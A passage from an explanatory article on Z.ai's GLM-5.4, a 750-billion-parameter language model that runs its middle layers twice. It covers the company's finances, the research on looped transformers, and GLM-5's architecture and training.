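# GLM-5.4: Z.ai's 750-billion-parameter looped language model

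## Background: the company and how its language models compute

GLM-5.4 is a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu or Zhipu AI. Z.ai released it on 23 November 2026 to subscribers of the GLM Coding Plan, which gives a quota of model use inside coding tools. On 2 December it opened the model to other developers through its API, which lets outside software call the model. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported on the day of the release that the model accepts images and has a context window of about a million tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one, and the context window is the most tokens it can consider at once. GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and it runs 28 of its layers twice for every token. Z.ai says it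 is as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters. Maier (2026) noted in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the launch announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model itself.

### Z.ai

The company started in Beijing in 2019. It grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), and Tsinghua still shares credit for the company's technical papers. The company used the name Zhipu AI abroad until 2025, when it adopted the brand Z.ai. It listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology on 8 January 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). It now files its accounts as Z.AI Co., Ltd.

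Z.ai was the first developer of large language models to list in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters article *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (Mo and Baptista, 2026). Its market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June 2026, after the release of GLM-5.2, an earlier model. By the end of August, its shares had lost nearly half of that value.

Within a year, Z.ai's main source of revenue shifted from installing models on customers' own machines to charging for use of its online platform and API. Installations made up 73.7% of its RMB724 million revenue in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The platform and API made up 86.5% in the first half of 2026, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

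| RMB million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 190.9 | 953.9 |
| Revenue from open platform and API | 29.1 | 825.2 |
| Gross profit | 95.4 | 251.6 |
| Research and development | 1,594.7 | 2,131.2 |
| Loss | 2,357.9 | 2,072.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752.0 | 1,964.1 |

Z.ai's headline loss narrowed as it grew, as the company says, but its own adjusted loss widened by 12.1%. Gross profit also fell from 50% of revenue to 26%, because hosted models earn a lower margin than installations on customers' premises. Z.ai spent more than twice its revenue on research alone, and investors cover the difference. *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reports that Z.ai set out to raise HK$31.4 billion in July 2026. The company's November filing with the stock exchange, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), shows RMB20.1 billion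 of outstanding convertible bonds due in 2027.

Z.ai sells hosted use of its models, so the cost of computing each token matters to it, and it cannot buy chips freely. On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine related companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The department listed them because, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2025), they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Exporters need a licence to supply them with anything that falls under US export regulations, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. According to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, since it already had the core technology it needed.

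Z.ai's business kept growing, but the company now relies heavily on Chinese chips to run its models, with more than 100,000 in service by its own count. The *Interim Results Announcement* identifies the chips' limited memory capacity and bandwidth as the main technical constraint. Some ways of making a model more capable need much more memory than others.

### From one token to the next

GLM models are transformers, as are nearly all current large language models. A transformer produces text one token at a time. Suppose a model is writing a Python function that sums prices into a variable named `total`. It has just written `return`, and the next token should be `total`.

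The model's first step, the embedding, is to look up `return` in a table that holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The list it finds is the token's hidden state. At this point it is the same for every `return` in every program, so it contains nothing about prices or a variable.

The hidden state then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it in two steps. Attention comes first, and brings in information from the surrounding text. The layer multiplies the hidden state by learned matrices to get three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of every token so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. If *q* is the current query, *k*ⱼ the key of token *j*, and *d* the length of these lists, then

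weight on token *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*)

The layer adds up the values of all these tokens in proportion to their weights, and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the hidden state. In the example, some layer might put a large weight on the line where `total` receives its sum, so that the hidden state of `return` now carries something about that variable. (In practice a layer does this many times in parallel, with different matrices.)

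The feed-forward part comes second. It looks at no other token. It passes the hidden state through further learned matrices with a non-linear function between them, and again adds the result. One layer therefore computes

*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h*, earlier tokens)
*h*″ = *h*′ + feed-forward(*h*′)

and the next layer starts from *h*″ with learned numbers of its own. Some models let neighbouring layers share part of this work. Even then, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out in an account of GLM-5.2, the hidden states go on changing from one layer to the next.

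After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process from the embedding step.

Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, but not those of the layers above it for the same token. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the stack has layers, one pass through the stack will not solve it. GLM-5, the base model that Z.ai released in February 2026, has 78 layers according to its published configuration file, which the research firm SemiAnalysis examined. The model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), by the GLM-5 Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua, gives the number as 80.

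### Parameters, experts and memory

The numbers in the learned matrices are the model's parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them, called its active parameters, to process any one token.

The gap comes from a design called a mixture of experts. In all but the first three layers of GLM-5, the feed-forward part consists of many separate sub-networks, called experts. *GLM-5* reports 256 of them. A small component scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them. The rest are not used for that token, though they may well be used for the next one.

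The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic the model does per token, while the total number determines how much memory it needs. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so GLM-5 performs about 80 billion operations per token, not counting the comparisons between queries and keys. Memory must hold all the parameters because any expert may be needed at any moment. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5 takes up about 744 gigabytes, far more than a single chip holds, and at two bytes it takes up twice that.

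Anyone can check such figures for GLM-5 because it has open weights, meaning that its parameters are free to download. Z.ai released them under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, but did not release the training data, as *GLM-5 Scales Up* notes. SemiAnalysis counted the parameters in the published files and got 754 billion, slightly more than Z.ai's own figure. Nobody outside the company could check GLM-5.4's count at its launch, because Z.ai planned to publish the weights only after "completing necessary safety hardening", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.4*.

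A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. To produce each new token, every layer needs the keys and values of the earlier tokens. These do not change once computed, because a token draws only on the text before it, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache gains an entry in every layer for every token, so it grows in proportion to the length of the context.

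To keep these entries small, GLM-5 uses a compressed format that takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for a common alternative its designers tested. Over 78 layers, the compressed entries still total about 45,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a million-token context would take up roughly 90 gigabytes for one user's session. GLM-5 also uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selected subset of the earlier ones. This saves computation, but the cache must still hold entries for every token, since any of them might be selected later.

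### Three ways to compute more

A developer who wants a more capable model can give it more parameters, have it write out more reasoning, or run more layers for each token. (Better training is a separate matter, and adds nothing to the work done per token.)

Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Z.ai raised the total parameter count from 355 billion to 744 billion but the active count only from 32 billion to 40 billion, according to its page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. The model could store about twice as much, while each token required only about a quarter more arithmetic. Z.ai draws a general rule from designs like this one, that total parameters set how much a model memorises, while active parameters and depth set how far it can reason. The *Interim Results Announcement* presents this as the company's reading of the research and gives no experiment that separates the two effects. The rule is a useful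 first approximation but probably too simple, because a model that has memorised a method does not have to work it out.

Written reasoning is called chain of thought. The model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each token of those steps passes through the whole stack of layers. Because the chosen token returns as input, what the last layer works out for one token can then influence the first layer for the next. This gets around the limit on consecutive steps without adding parameters. Developers can also adjust the amount of reasoning to the task. GLM-5.2, for example, has two levels of effort and a setting that turns reasoning off. Reasoning takes time because the tokens have to be generated one after another, and each token adds to the key-value cache. Each new token enters the stack only as its embedding from the vocabulary, so the model can use the rest of what it had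 worked out only through attention to the cache.

Running more layers per token normally requires adding layers to the model, which means more parameters to train and store. A looped transformer instead runs a group of its layers more than once with the same weights. Each pass takes the hidden state from the previous pass and refines it further before the model outputs a token. Raschka calls the total number of layer runs the effective depth, to distinguish it from the number of distinct layers. The extra runs add computation and time for every token, but the weights take up no more memory, which makes the design attractive to a company whose chips are short of memory.

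In August 2026, three months before GLM-5.4 came out, Z.ai told investors that finding a flaw in software means following a chain of some twenty causes and effects to the end without a break. The company argued that this ability comes from depth, not from the number of parameters, and described its evidence at the time as preliminary validation in early experiments. Looping through the same weights a second time cannot supply a fact that the weights do not contain, and a model of two or three trillion parameters has far more room for such facts. GLM-5.4 stays close to GLM-5 in total size and uses its additional computation for a second run through 28 layers.

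## 2018 to November 2026: research on running the same layers more than once

### The Universal Transformer

Looping is nearly as old as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, replaced the stack of different layers with one layer that the model applies over and over. They wanted to fix a weakness of early transformers, which often failed at tasks as simple as copying a string if it was longer than the strings in training. Recurrent neural networks, the older design for text, repeat one operation for every symbol they read. The Universal Transformer also repeats one operation, but over depth, and each step revises the hidden states of all the tokens at once:

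*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁ + *P*ₜ)

Here *f* is the layer, including its attention and feed-forward parts, and its weights are the same at every step *t*. *P*ₜ is a fixed set of numbers that encodes the token's position and the step number, so the layer can act differently on the third step than on the first.

Dehghani and colleagues also let tokens take different numbers of steps, using a halting mechanism that Alex Graves had devised for recurrent networks in 2016. At each step, a small learned function turns a token's hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, which the model adds to that token's running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the model stops updating the token and copies its state forward until all the other tokens have stopped or the model reaches a maximum number of steps. On bAbI, a set of questions about short stories, tokens took an average of 2.3 steps when the answer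 depended on one sentence of the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three.

With 10,000 training examples per bAbI task, an ordinary transformer got 15.2% of answers wrong and failed 10 of the 20 tasks, while the Universal Transformer got about 0.2% wrong and failed none. In a copying test, both models trained on strings of 40 digits and were then tested on strings of 400. The Universal Transformer copied 35% of the strings without a mistake, and the ordinary transformer 3%. When adding numbers of that length, the Universal Transformer got 2% of the sums right and the ordinary transformer 0%. On English-to-German translation, the Universal Transformer scored 28.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and the ordinary transformer scored 28.0.

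The translation result is weaker than it looks because the looped model used more computation. Both models had the same number of parameters, but the looped model held them all in one layer, so each pass through that layer took about as much arithmetic as the other model's whole stack. Halting helped on several small reasoning tasks, but it made translation slightly worse and did not contribute to this result.

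Banino and colleagues called the halting mechanism "notably unstable" when they proposed a replacement in 2021. Later versions of the Universal Transformer often left it out, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026). *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to tell whether a path connected two points in a graph. The number of steps the model learned to take barely grew with the length of the path, and its accuracy fell to chance from eight hops onward. The paper therefore sets the number of steps externally rather than having the model learn it. GLM-5.4 also uses a fixed number, with two passes for every token.

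### Why depth can help without new parameters

Shared layers did not catch on in language models at first, mainly because they predicted text less well than separate layers did with the same amount of compute. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues focused on reasoning rather than text prediction. They argued that many reasoning problems need a lot of depth but few parameters, and began with artificial tasks that separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

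One task was to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. A model with a single layer, run once, got 0.0% of the 32-number sums right. The same design with the layer run twelve times got 99.6%, and a model with twelve separate layers got 100%. Another task was to follow a chain through a string of letters. The model had to find the previous occurrence of the last letter, read the letter after it, and repeat the process with that letter, for 32 hops. One layer run once scored 49.0%, one layer run six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%. On symbolic versions of school maths problems, one layer run eight times and eight separate layers both scored 73.2%.

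These tasks can all be solved by repeating a short procedure, which a model needs to store only once. Saunshi and colleagues proved a version of this for combining *n* elements of a mathematical group, a generalisation of addition. They showed that one layer can do it in a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. This is plausible because the grouping of the elements does not affect the result, so a model can combine neighbours in pairs, then combine the pairs, halving the number that remain each time. This takes five rounds for 32 elements and six for 64.

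They also proved that a looped model can reproduce *T* steps of chain of thought with *T* loops. Each run through the layers produces one written token in a chain of thought, whereas each loop revises the hidden state at every position. These revised states are the "latent thoughts" of the title. Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Memorised facts, by contrast, must already be in the weights. To test how far this division holds in real text, Saunshi and colleagues trained language models of up to a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Their most relevant comparison here is between 12 layers run twice and 24 separate layers.

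If each layer has 40 million parameters, the 24 separate layers hold 960 million and the 12 looped ones hold 480 million. Both models run 24 layers for every token, at two operations per parameter, or about 1.9 billion operations per token. Looping halves the memory needed for the weights. The key-value cache stays the same size unless the passes share entries, because the second pass computes new keys and values from the changed hidden state.

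| | 12 layers, run once | 12 layers, run twice | 12 layers, middle 4 run four times | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer runs per token | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.81 | 7.40 |
| Questions answered from memory (%) | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a supplied text (%) | 26.9 | 30.8 | 32.3 | 33.9 |
| Maths word problems (%) | 26.7 | 34.3 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
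| Simple reasoning tasks (%) | 35.7 | 51.2 | 56.5 | 47.5 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Running the 12 layers twice closed about a third of the perplexity gap between the 12-layer and 24-layer models, and a similar share of the gap on questions answered from memory. On maths and the simple reasoning tasks, the 12-layer model run twice did better than the 24-layer model. A typical simple reasoning task gives the model a chain of assignments, such as *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a*, *d* = *b*, and asks for *d*.

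The maths result calls for some caution because the advantage over 24 separate layers disappeared when Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle four layers, using the same amount of compute. Most other scores improved. Later models, including GLM-5.4, also loop the middle layers. The scores were also low throughout, since these were small models with no training in written reasoning.

More loops kept raising accuracy, with each doubling of the number of layer runs adding about the same number of points. On the simple reasoning tasks, adding depth by looping raised accuracy 1.19 times as fast as adding depth with new layers.

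In another experiment, Saunshi and colleagues trained a model with 24 separate layers but added a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. The penalty raised the model's maths score from 29.3% to 36.4% and barely changed its perplexity. At least part of the reasoning benefit of looping therefore comes from having similar layers, and a developer with enough memory can get that part without a loop. The researchers did not establish why similar layers improve reasoning.

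### The looped language models of 2025

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, took looping to a much greater depth. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. The first two, called the prelude, run once and turn the tokens into hidden states **e**. The next four form the loop, and the last two, the coda, run once and produce the output. With *r* passes through the loop the model computes

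**s**ᵢ = *R*(**e**, **s**ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, …, *r*

and the coda reads **s**ᵣ. At 32 passes, the usual number in training, this makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer runs.

Two details keep such a long loop stable. The starting state **s**₀ is random, which trains the loop to reach much the same result wherever it begins. Every pass also receives **e** again, so the original input does not fade. Geiping and colleagues compare this to solving an equation by successive approximation, where each step has to use the data again.

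Huginn's developers trained it on 800 billion tokens and drew the number of passes at random for each small batch, so that users could later choose the depth. To save memory, the training algorithm traced errors back through only the last eight passes. The finished model scored higher on reasoning benchmarks when it ran more passes, sometimes much higher. The gains levelled off early on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but continued over many more passes on the school maths problems of GSM8K.

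Geiping and colleagues estimate that Huginn, at its deepest setting, uses about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. About 1.5 billion of its parameters are in the loop, so 32 passes are equivalent to 48 billion parameters, and the parts that run once add 1.5 billion. This does not mean that Huginn is as good as a model of that size. Its training data leaned heavily towards code and maths, and the team had the resources for only one large run, so it could not test how much the data contributed.

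In 2025, Mixture-of-Recursions revived the idea of varying depth by token, using a small router to set how many times each token passes through a shared block. Ouro, a family of looped language models from the same year, applied far more training to the approach. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) notes that Huginn and Ouro together brought looping to about 3 billion parameters and trillion-token training. The two often matched much larger ordinary models, but each extra pass also adds computation in training, so a small model that matches a large one did not necessarily take less computation to train.

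### The deficit at equal training compute

How well looped models compare with ordinary ones depends largely on what is held equal. With the same number of parameters and the same training data, looped models predict text better. With the same number of layer runs, and the best choice of model size and data for each model, more looping makes predictions strictly worse. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) lists both findings. They are compatible because the looped model uses more computation in the first comparison and has fewer parameters in the second.

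Schwethelm and colleagues measured the second effect across 116 training runs. All their main models ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary one had 20 separate layers. The looped ones kept two separate layers at each end and filled the 16 runs in between with eight layers run twice, four layers run four times or two layers run eight times. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

loss = *E* + *A* (*N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ + *r*^φ *N*ₗₒₒₚ)^−α + *B* *D*^−β

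Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, *D* the number of training tokens and *r* the number of passes. *N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ counts the parameters that run once and *N*ₗₒₒₚ those in the loop, while *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much a second pass helps, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as a second set of layers.

The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. With two passes, each looped parameter counts as 2^0.46 ≈ 1.38 parameters. If that carries over to the earlier example, 12 layers run twice predict text about as well as 16.5 separate layers would, but use as much compute as 24. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

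The looped models' loss was higher by 0.03 to 0.06 at two passes, 0.05 to 0.08 at four and 0.09 to 0.12 at eight. A difference of 0.05 means about 5% more perplexity. Saunshi and colleagues used different data, but their results fit this quite well. Their perplexities for the 12-layer model run twice and the 24-layer model correspond to a loss difference of 0.065.

In a larger test, with about 20 times the computation of the biggest runs in the fit, a model with four passes still trailed by 0.061. This is stronger evidence than the fit alone, but the test was tiny by commercial standards. The same computation would train GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters, on fewer than 2 billion tokens.

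The size of the deficit also depends on how the loop is designed and trained. φ fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues traced errors back through only the last few passes, as Huginn's training did. Adding hyperconnections, which carry several parallel streams of hidden states between passes, raised φ to 0.65, but a second pass was still worth clearly less than new layers.

These results measure how well a model predicts text, which depends heavily on knowledge. On reasoning benchmarks, looped models score close to or above ordinary models that use the same amount of computation, as Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge. A company that sells access to a hosted model might accept higher training costs for one that needs less memory to run, since it pays for training once and for running the model on every request.

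There is less evidence on mixture-of-experts models, the type GLM-5.4 belongs to. Looping might hurt such a model less. Its router works from the hidden state, which the first pass has changed, so the second pass can send a token to different experts and use weights that the first pass left idle. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites one 2026 result in which the computation saved by a looped mixture of experts grew with scale. That result relies on proprietary data and a proprietary design, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) offers a formula that covers both the number of passes and the sparsity of the experts. Two earlier analyses of such models, also from 2026, had fixed the number of passes at two.

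### Converting a trained model

Adding the loop late in training avoids much of the extra computation. The developer takes an ordinary trained model, picks a run of layers, feeds the output of the last one back into the first, and continues training until the model has learned to use the extra pass. If the loop doubles the computation per token but is present for only the last tenth of the tokens, training takes 10% more computation instead of 100% more.

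Repeating a group of layers can work even though the first layer in the group has never received the last one's output, partly because each transformer layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The group's output therefore still resembles its input. Geiping and colleagues cite studies of ordinary models in which the middle layers are largely interchangeable, while the first and last layers differ from the rest. These findings suggest looping only the middle layers.

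In 2025 Sean McLeish, who had worked on Huginn, led a project called "retrofitted recurrence" that converted small trained models in this way. The team raised the number of passes gradually during the further training, which reduced the computation it needed. On maths, the converted models did better than the same models after ordinary further training with equal computation. This differs from the comparison in which looping shows a deficit, because both models start with the same trained weights and only the further training differs.

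In a related method called gradual stacking, a developer starts with a shallow model and deepens it during training by duplicating layers, and the copies can then learn different weights. According to Saunshi and colleagues, this made training faster and improved reasoning at a given perplexity. Converting a model to a loop also adds depth, but it keeps the copies identical and so needs no memory for new weights.

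Schwethelm and colleagues list retrofitting among the methods that affect φ but leave measuring its effect to future work. Their value of 0.46 therefore does not apply directly to converted models such as GLM-5.4.

### Inkling 2 Mini

On 20 November 2026, three days before GLM-5.4 came out, Mira Murati's American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model for practical use. It is a mixture of experts with 26.4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop in about 20 gigabytes of memory. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the middle layers run three times for every token.

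Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers. The first six and the last six run once, and the twelve between them run three times, for a total of 48 layer runs (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). Each token uses 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion if the repeated passes are counted separately.

The lab also tested a version without loops, which Constantin reports cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computation at run time to match the looped one. Looping is therefore attractive to a company with many users. The difference in training cost is surprisingly small, though, given that the loops add almost 60% to the parameters used per token. Perhaps the lab looped the model for only part of its training, or the two versions processed different amounts of text.

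Thinking Machines released a second model for research, in which users can vary the number of passes. With one pass and no written reasoning, it could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds, and with three passes this rose to 37 seconds. On a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had in training. More passes also helped on tests with long contexts. On four tests of factual knowledge they did not help at all. This is the same division that Saunshi and colleagues found, and it is cleaner evidence, because here the weights stay the same and only the number of passes changes. (Reasoning that a model does not write down is also harder to monitor, which the lab examined at length.)

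Thinking Machines reports that Inkling 2 Mini solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark, more than any other open-weight model below 100 billion parameters. But in an outside test, reported in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it 20 points on its index of general ability, the same score as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model of about the same total size. Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens per task than Qwen but used about 2.8 times less computation. Each task took Inkling 9 minutes and cost $0.59, compared with 38 minutes and $3.53 for Qwen.

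That comparison doesn't show that the loop produced the saving. Inkling is a mixture of experts, which alone would make it much cheaper to run than Qwen3.8 27B, which uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token. Other models also get such results for less money than Inkling. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 28 points for $0.15 per task.

A looped model runs slower on a laptop than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters, because the processor normally has to read the looped weights again on each pass. The lab includes these repeated reads in its speed estimates. Looping therefore saves memory capacity but not bandwidth, and Z.ai's chips are short of both.

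Thinking Machines released the weights of both models on the day of the announcement, so researchers could change the number of passes and measure the effect, which they could not do with GLM-5.4 at its launch. The company released the Inkling 2 Mini weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

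## February to August 2026: the GLM-5 base model and the coding models built on it

### A larger, shallower successor to GLM-4.5

Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by converting a model from the GLM-5 family rather than training it from scratch. The family began on 11 February 2026, when the company published the weights of GLM-5. Before that, Z.ai had offered the model anonymously on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, under the name Pony Alpha. By the company's preliminary count, a quarter of users took it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and fewer than half guessed that it was GLM-5.

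The technical report *GLM-5* compares the new base model with that of GLM-4.5, from July 2025. (A base model is the result of training on large amounts of text, before the developer teaches it to reason at length, use tools and answer users.)

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 23 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
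| Layers | 92 | 78 |
| Experts in each expert layer | 160 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 8, plus 1 that every token uses | 8, plus 1 that every token uses |
| Numbers in a hidden state | 5,120 | 6,144 |

The report's table of dimensions adds up to 78 layers for GLM-5, so the 80 in its text is probably rounded.

GLM-5 has fewer layers than its predecessor to reduce data movement between chips. A large model's experts are spread across many chips, so in every expert layer each token's hidden state has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Instead of using more layers, Z.ai made each layer wider and gave it more experts.

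The effect on the base model was mixed. GLM-5's base model scored higher than GLM-4.5's on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (36.0% against 30.0%), and on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench (34.4% against 28.1%). It scored lower in maths, with 68.8% against 79.4% on GSM8K and 56.4% against 61.0% on the harder MATH. These results are consistent with what Z.ai later told investors, that total parameters govern memory and depth governs reasoning. But the training data also changed. The GLM-5 Team excluded AI-generated and template-based texts from the maths and science data, which alone might explain the lower maths scores.

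GLM-4.5 was trained on 23 trillion tokens, of which 15 trillion were general text and eight trillion were code, reasoning and agent data, according to KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI*. GLM-5 was trained on 27 trillion tokens of general text and code, then in three shorter stages with increasingly long inputs: a trillion tokens at lengths up to 32,000, 500 billion at up to 128,000 and 50 billion at up to 200,000. The later stages contained more long documents and more records of agents at work. The team also combined about 10 million GitHub issues with the code changes that addressed them and the relevant source files, so that the model would train on whole software problems and not only finished code.

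### Sparse attention, step by step

Comparing each new token with every earlier one takes a lot of computation at 200,000 tokens, so GLM-5 uses a form of sparse attention from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. In each layer, a small component called an indexer selects which earlier tokens the layer attends to.

Take the earlier example of a model that has just written `return` and needs to find the variable `total`, this time in a large codebase. From the hidden state of `return`, the indexer computes 32 short queries **q**ⱼ of 128 numbers each, and a weight *w*ⱼ for each query. Every earlier token *s* already has an indexer key **k**ₛ, also 128 numbers long. The indexer gives each earlier token the score

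score(*s*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · max(0, **q**ⱼ·**k**ₛ)

It then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The attention step compares the full query with the keys of only those tokens and mixes their values. In a context of 200,000 tokens, they make up about 1% of the total. The model makes a new selection for each token.

The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but it does so with fewer multiplications than full attention needs. When GLM-5 generates text, full attention makes 64 comparisons per earlier token, each on lists of 576 numbers, which comes to 36,864 multiplications. The indexer makes 32 comparisons on lists of 128, or 4,096 multiplications. At 128,000 tokens of context, scoring every token and then applying full attention to 2,048 of them takes about an eighth of the multiplications that full attention to every token would need.

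The saving is smaller in practice. *GLM-5* reports a 1.5- to 2-fold saving for long sequences, or about half the computation at 128,000 tokens. Part of the difference may come from memory access, since chips read an unbroken cache more efficiently than 2,048 scattered entries.

Z.ai added the indexers after the base model had finished its long-input training. It first trained the indexers in a warm-up of 1,000 steps, each with 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens. It then trained the model on another 20 billion tokens to adapt it to reading only the selected tokens. The two phases together used about 23 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the model's training data, whereas DeepSeek had used 944 billion for its own conversion. Z.ai had therefore already changed this model's architecture once through brief continued training before it turned to looping.

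The sparse version equalled or beat the full-attention version on three of four tests with 128,000-token inputs. On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from more than one passage, it scored 63.0 against the full-attention version's 66.3. The GLM-5 Team calls the method "lossless by construction", which is too strong. The cache keeps every token, but tokens outside the indexer's top 2,048 have no influence on that step, so the result depends on how well the indexer ranks them. In a trial with the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, training only the indexer cut the score on RULER, a long-context test, from 79.2 to 71.4 at 128,000 tokens. Training the whole model for another 150 billion tokens recovered all but 0.35 points of the loss.

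The alternatives did worse. When the team let every second layer of a 9-billion-parameter model read only a window of recent tokens, the model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell by 30 points, even after 190 billion tokens of further training. Choosing more carefully which layers to restrict reduced the loss to about 6 points.

Reinforcement learning was also sensitive to how the tokens were selected. Some fast routines for picking the top 2,048 do not always return the same tokens for the same scores, and the model deteriorated sharply after a few training steps with them. Z.ai switched to a slightly slower routine that always gives the same result and froze the indexers for the rest of the training.

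### Why listings give 744, 750, 753 or 754 billion parameters

SemiAnalysis counts exactly 753,864,139,008 parameters in GLM-5, which exceeds Z.ai's figure of 744 billion by almost exactly the number in one layer. Each expert has three matrices of 6,144 × 2,048 numbers, or about 37.7 million parameters. The 257 experts in each of 75 layers total 728 billion. The total rises to 743.9 billion with attention, the indexers, the ordinary feed-forward parts of the first three layers, the components that route tokens to experts and the vocabulary tables.

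The remaining 10 billion belong to an additional layer that only speeds up generation. It guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks the guesses together and keeps those it agrees with. In a test on Z.ai's own prompts, GLM-5 advanced 2.76 tokens at a time in this way, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The model can produce text without this layer, so there is a good case for leaving it out of the count. (A caption in the technical report describes a different rule, which includes the additional layer and omits the vocabulary tables. That would give 752 billion, so the caption is probably wrong.)

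The figure of 753 billion comes from later versions. The hosting company Featherless lists 753.3 billion parameters on its page *GLM-5.3*. According to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, each group of four layers has shared one indexer since GLM-5.2. Sharing makes 58 of the 78 indexers unnecessary, which removes 0.54 billion parameters at about 9.4 million each. Subtracting that from 753.86 billion gives 753.3 billion, so sharing very likely explains the lower count. Z.ai's figure of 750 billion for GLM-5.4 is rounded, and the company had already used it for GLM-5.

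### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Z.ai fine-tuned the base model on example conversations, solutions and agent runs, then trained it in three stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The first stage covered maths, science, code and problems that call for tools. Z.ai chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. GLM-5 made 32 attempts at each problem, and an automatic judge marked each one right or wrong. Training then compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If eight of the 32 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. These values are then rescaled according to how much the rewards in the group vary. A problem that the model always or never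 solves has no effect on training, because every attempt's reward equals the average.

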